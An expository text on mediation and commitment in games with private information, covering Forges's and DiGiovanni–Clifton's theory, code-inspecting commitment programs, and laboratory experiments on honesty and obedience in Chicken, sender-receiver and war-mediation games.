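Commitment can also help in the sender-receiver game, where the receiver's actions x, y and z give a type a sender 2, 0 and −1, and a type b sender 1, 2 and 0. The receiver gets 3 from x against type a or z against type b, and always gets 2 from y. He could hand his move over to a mediator that plays x if the sender reports "a" and y if she reports "b". An honest report then gives either type 2, her highest possible payoff, so she reports honestly. The receiver averages 2.5, compared with 2 if he chooses the action himself.

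No adviser could do this, because a receiver advised to play y would know that he faced type b and would play z instead.

The receiver does even better if the mediator always plays x after "a" and tosses a coin between y and z after "b". Type b then gets 1 whether or not she lies, and the receiver averages 2.75. This is the most he can get if the mediator has to rely on the sender's report, because type b would lie under any rule designed to give him more.

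Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, finds the payoffs that players can achieve by making their actions conditional on each other's commitments, after each has learned her own type. They are exactly the payoffs that meet three conditions:

- They are feasible, meaning that some rule for choosing actions for each type profile produces them.
- They are incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain if the rule treated her as another type.
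- They are individually rational, meaning that the others have a way to punish each player that leaves none of her types better off than under the rule.

The same punishment has to deter every type, as it does when a strong mediator responds to silence. Obedience is not one of the conditions because the players' commitments bind them. A mediator that acts on unverified reports faces the same conditions.

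The order of events matters because a receiver who could still withdraw after the sender reported "b" would do so and play z. Forges (2016), in *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, studies this harder case, in which players talk without a mediator and can still reject a contract after exchanging information.

Without private types, players who repeat a game forever can achieve the same results as players who make binding commitments in a single play. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* studies a class of games with private types, including contributions to public goods, and shows that commitments there can achieve everything that repetition can, as well as some results that repetition cannot.

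### Revealing a secret on conditions

If players can also prove their types, the incentive compatibility condition is no longer needed. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, study players who can make both their actions and the disclosure of their types depend on the others' commitments. The players they have in mind are computer agents that can inspect each other's code.

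Their main example is about war; the numbers here are invented. A challenger offers a defender a share of a territory worth 1. The defender is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30% chance. War costs each side 0.1, so a strong defender expects 0.6 from fighting and a weak one expects 0.2. If the challenger offers 0.2, only a weak defender accepts, and the challenger averages 0.5. If it offers 0.6, both types accept, but the challenger keeps only 0.4. It therefore offers 0.2, and war breaks out half the time.

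Inspectors could confirm that the defender is strong, but they would also discover its weak point, which the challenger would then attack. A strong defender therefore prefers to fight. It can instead agree to an inspection on the condition that the challenger commits to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.65 to a strong defender and 0.25 to a weak one. Both types of defender and the challenger then gain 0.05 on average. Commitments without inspection could not achieve this, because a weak defender would claim to be strong. If a strong defender could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would not need these conditions. It would prove its strength, and the challenger would conclude that any defender that did not was weak.

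Conditional promises can easily become circular. If each of two countries promises to disclose its secret only if the other does, the promises are kept whether both disclose or neither does. If the first country wants to match the second's choice and the second wants to do the opposite of the first, no outcome satisfies both. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* warns of circular reasoning and of commitments that leave the outcome undetermined.

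DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid the problem in the same way as Forges. Each player chooses a commitment device, and the devices respond to which devices the others have chosen, not to what those devices will do:

1. All players choose their devices at the same time, knowing only their own types. In equilibrium, each chooses a prescribed device.
2. Each prescribed device checks the others' choices and reveals its owner's type to every player who has also chosen a prescribed device.
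3. If everyone has, all the types are known and the devices carry out the desired actions.
4. If one player has chosen a different device, the others still learn each other's types, but they hide them from her and carry out a punishment.

Each device checks only choices that players have already made, so the devices do not depend on each other in a circle. They act on verified types, so a player cannot pass as another type. She can deviate only by refusing to take part and accepting the punishment. The other players hide their types from a player who refuses, because she might otherwise use this information to make the punishment less severe. The equilibrium payoffs of this game are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational.

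However, the devices punish any player whose device is different, even if it would have acted in the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design programs that respond to what the other programs do. They build on Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. Two copies simulate each other until one simulation cooperates unconditionally, which leads all the earlier ones to cooperate too. If the probability is 1%, this takes about 100 simulations on average.

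With more than two players, each program has to simulate several others, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. The programs therefore share their random draws so that all the simulations at one level stop together. A program may still reveal its owner's type or cooperate when it shouldn't. A player who cheats can exploit this, so the result is only an approximate equilibrium.

### Advice or action, trust or verification

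A trusted mediator that can both act and verify types can do what these devices do. The table gives the conditions for each kind of mediator when there is a common prior, along with the best results in two games. For the prisoner's dilemma, it shows the highest payoff each player can get if both get the same. For the sender-receiver game, it shows the highest average payoff for each player, though the two generally can't both be reached under the same rule.

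| | Trusts reports | Verifies reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Advises** | Communication equilibria: players must have no reason to lie, disobey or do both. Prisoner's dilemma 1, receiver 2.5, sender 1.5 | Bayesian solutions in which no type gains by staying silent. Prisoner's dilemma 1, receiver 3, sender 1.5 |
| **Acts** | Feasible payoffs that are incentive compatible and individually rational. Prisoner's dilemma 3, receiver 2.75, sender 2 | Feasible payoffs that are individually rational. Prisoner's dilemma 3, receiver 3, sender 2 |

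## Do people tell a mediator the truth and take its advice?

A communication equilibrium relies on players understanding the game and expecting each other to be honest and obedient. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying volunteers according to how well they do in games with a mediator.

### Taking advice in Chicken

Obedience is easiest to test in Chicken, because players have no private information to lie about. Cason and Sharma, in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, used a version in which a driver who dares alone gets 48 and the other gets 9. Two drivers who swerve get 39 each, and two who dare get 3 each. The mediator recommended that just one driver dare with probability 3/4, with each driver equally likely to be chosen, and otherwise recommended that both swerve. If both obey, each expects about 31, more than the 28.5 they would expect from tossing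 a coin to decide who dares.

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010), players followed this advice about 80% of the time. They earned well above the mixed-equilibrium payoff, but less than 31. Under this rule, a player told to swerve expects 21 whether she swerves or dares, provided that the other player obeys. If she even slightly suspects that a player told to dare might swerve instead, she does better by daring.

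To find out why people disobeyed, Cason and Sharma had them play against robots that always took the advice. The players' behaviour then matched the correlated equilibrium, even when another person received the robot's earnings. People had therefore disobeyed because they were unsure what the other player would do, not because they cared about the other player's payoff. The experiment gives much more reason to doubt that players expect each other to comply than to doubt that they are willing to obey.

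Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people also follow advice that makes them worse off. In their version, a lone darer gets 9 and the other driver 3, two drivers who swerve get 7 each, and two who dare get nothing. Players faced changing opponents and received advice in half of the rounds. The mediator used one of four rules:

| Rule | Both swerve | Only one dares | Both dare | Each expects | Correlated equilibrium? |
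|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nash" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| "Good" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | Yes |
| "Bad" | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4.8 | Yes |
| "Very good" | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 6.8 | No |

Without advice, people played roughly as in the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player 5.4 on average. When they got advice, they followed it more often under the first two rules than under the last two. In nearly all cases they followed it more often than chance would predict, but under every rule they sometimes disobeyed it.

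The theory predicts that the "very good" rule will fail, since a player who hears "swerve" expects about 6.6 by obeying and 8 by daring. It does not predict the trouble with the "bad" rule, which players do best to follow if they expect others to follow it. But if they expect others to ignore it, they can return to the mixed equilibrium and get 5.4 instead of 4.8. People seem to trust others to comply only when the advice improves on what they could get without it. If this is true more widely, mediators may find it hard in practice to bring about the worst outcomes that are possible in theory.

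### Telling the mediator the truth

Blume and colleagues tested honesty with a game much like the one with the carrier pigeon. With the types and actions renamed to match that game, the payoffs were as follows, with the sender's first:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type a** | 110, 120 | 60, 100 | 10, 0 |
| **Type b** | 80, 0 | 130, 90 | 10, 120 |

The two types are equally likely. As in the pigeon game, the receiver learns nothing from direct talk in equilibrium and plays y. The mediator always passes on a report of "b", but changes "a" to "b" half the time. With this mediator, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reports honestly and the receiver plays x after "a" and y after "b". This raises the sender's expected payoff from 95 to 107.5 and the receiver's from 95 to 100.

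The experiment involved 456 students in Hong Kong, who each played 60 rounds with randomly chosen partners. Some talked directly and others used the mediator. These are the results for the last ten rounds:

| | Direct talk | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Type b senders who reported "b" | 12% | 75% |
| Receivers who played x after "a" | 13% | 68% |
| Sender's average payoff | 80.9 | 85.8 |
| Receiver's average payoff | 85.6 | 90.4 |

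In the first ten rounds of direct talk, 39% of type b senders were honest, but most of them learned to lie. With the mediator, 79% were honest in the first ten rounds and 75% in the last ten. This is good evidence that a noisy channel makes people more honest, although a quarter of type b senders still lied when honesty would have paid them more in equilibrium.

Receivers could have averaged 95 by ignoring every message and playing y, but they earned less than that with or without the mediator. After hearing "b" from the mediator, 23% of them played z, which is a mistake whatever the senders do. Since the mediator turns half of the "a" reports into "b", the chance that "b" comes from a type b sender is at most 67%, and z beats y only if that chance is above 77%. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the players treated the mediator as if it passed on every message unchanged.

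The wording of messages can also affect whether mediation helps. In an early version of the study, it made no difference whether the messages named types or actions. In the published version, Blume and colleagues report that the mediator failed to improve communication when the language did not fit the mediator's rule. The choice of words is irrelevant in equilibrium theory, so a designer who relies on it alone could miss this problem.

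Experiments on sensitive questions have had similar results. In one, described in an overview by Blume and colleagues, people were more truthful under Stanley Warner's survey method than when asked directly, but not completely truthful, so a researcher who assumed full honesty would get the wrong estimate. In another, by Sylvain Chassang and Christian Zehnder, a mediator improved the information that an organisation got from whistleblowers.

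### Making peace without force

In all these experiments, each player had to either tell the mediator the truth or follow its advice, but not both. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies two sides on the brink of war, who have to do both. A mediator meets each side privately and then recommends how to divide what they are fighting over. If either side refuses the recommendation, they go to war.

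Suppose that two countries dispute a territory worth 100. Each is strong or weak with equal probability, and only it knows which. War destroys 30 of the value. A strong country that fights a weak one takes the remaining 70, and evenly matched countries expect 35 each. A strong country therefore expects 52.5 from war and would not agree to split everything evenly in all cases. The mediator's best rule is this:

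| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 with probability 5/8 and 50–50 with probability 3/8 |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 half of the time, and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

The risk that the mediator will quit keeps weak countries honest. A weak country's expected payoff is 43.75 whether it admits its weakness or claims to be strong, so it gains nothing by lying. Peace prevails seven times out of eight.

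An arbitrator who could impose terms would do no better than the mediator. Its best rule gives a strong country 62.5 against a weak one, and otherwise does the same as the mediator. A mediator cannot recommend 62.5, because the strong country would realise that its opponent was weak and fight for 70. The mediator instead recommends sometimes 70 and sometimes 50, which also averages 62.5. When a strong country hears "50–50", the chance that its opponent is weak is 3/7, so war would give it 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, and it is just willing to accept.

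This works because even the arbitrator cannot force anyone into arbitration, so it has to offer a strong country at least what that country expects from war without knowing its opponent's strength. When the mediator recommends 70 or quits, a strong country gets exactly what war would have given it. Any overall gain or loss from mediation must therefore come from the 50–50 recommendations, and a strong country that is willing to take part is also willing to accept 50–50 when the mediator recommends it. Power over actions, which was decisive in the prisoner's dilemma, therefore adds nothing here.

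If the countries talked openly, a strong one would always know when it faced a weak one and would insist on 70. Weak countries would then be more tempted to lie, so more pairs of strong countries would have to go to war to deter them. In the best honest equilibrium, the chance of peace is 80% instead of 87.5%.

The mediator's advantage over open talks disappears if strong countries are rarer. When only a third are strong, the best mediator recommends 70–30 to a mismatched pair three-quarters of the time and quits otherwise. It always quits if both countries claim to be strong. The probability of peace is then 78%. A strong country always learns whom it faces, and open talks can do as well if the countries can hold a public lottery.

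The mediator must also be able to commit to quitting, even though its aim is peace. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator without this ability may be no more effective than direct talks. They also cite Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who found that mediation has no advantage when each side's secret is how much war would cost it rather than how likely it is to win.

### More honesty, but no more peace

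Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this model with the numbers above. Their 144 participants, mostly students in New York, played in 12 sessions. The chance of being strong was one half in six sessions and one third in the others. After some practice, everyone played 20 rounds under each of three conditions:

- **Direct talk:** the two players sent each other messages about their strength, and each then demanded 30, 50 or 70, or walked out. Incompatible demands led to war.
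- **Computer mediator:** a computer followed the best rule, which stayed on a screen in front of everyone.
- **Human mediator:** another participant received the reports and recommended a division, without announcing any rule.

The last column shows the best equilibrium with the computer:

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (half strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
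| Weak players who admitted it (a third strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace (half strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Peace (a third strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to a computer mediator as to their opponent. Strong players were honest more than 80% of the time when half of the players were strong, and more than 65% of the time when a third were, whether they were talking to the computer or their opponent. But the computer mediator didn't make peace more frequent, and human mediators did slightly worse.

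When half of the players were strong, the extra war occurred mainly because weak players who claimed to be strong made the computer quit more often, and because strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50–50 recommendations.

### Why the mediator failed

Casella and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the blurring. A strong player who hears "50–50" is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting if everyone is honest. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, the chance that her opponent is weak rises above 3/7, and she should fight. When all strong players do this, the probability of peace drops from 87.5% to about 56%, no matter how rare the lies are.

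Strong players may also refuse a 50–50 split when everyone is honest. A strong player who expects the others to refuse should refuse too, because accepting can't prevent a war with a strong opponent and gets her 50 instead of 70 against a weak one. So the same rule has a peaceful equilibrium and a much less peaceful one, along with many others in which players lie to varying degrees. As in Chicken, the outcome depends on whether players expect others to comply.

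Neither explanation is enough by itself. The first predicts that strong players will reject every 50–50 recommendation once anybody lies, but those who had reported honestly accepted nearly two-thirds of them. It also cannot explain the results of the six sessions in which a third of the players were strong, because the rule there involved no blurring and a few lies should have reduced peace only slightly. The second is hard to test because so many outcomes fit some equilibrium, but four of those six sessions had less peace than the equilibrium in which weak players were as honest as they were in the session.

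Casella and colleagues add a third explanation that applies to both kinds of session. Many choices that lead to war barely reduce the earnings of the player who makes them. When a third of the players were strong, for example, a strong player could claim to be weak, reject whatever the computer recommended and take 70 from a weak opponent by force. She would have earned the same by reporting honestly, with less war. In both kinds of session, more than 90% of players lost less than 5% by not choosing the best response when they were strong, and 64% lost less than 5% when they were weak. Their choices were far from random, but the theory's best equilibrium depends on people making many decisions correctly even when those decisions hardly affect their own earnings.

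A designer can make the rule less fragile by accepting a slightly lower chance of peace in theory. Blume and colleagues similarly chose a mediator that gave receivers a clear reason to play y, and their players earned more with it than by talking directly. In the conflict game with half of the players strong, the mediator could recommend 50–50 to mismatched pairs 20% of the time instead of 37.5%, and to pairs of strong players 35% of the time instead of 50%. If everyone were honest and obedient, there would be peace 84% of the time. Strong players would still have reason to accept 50–50 if two in five weak players lied, but not if they expected other strong players to refuse.
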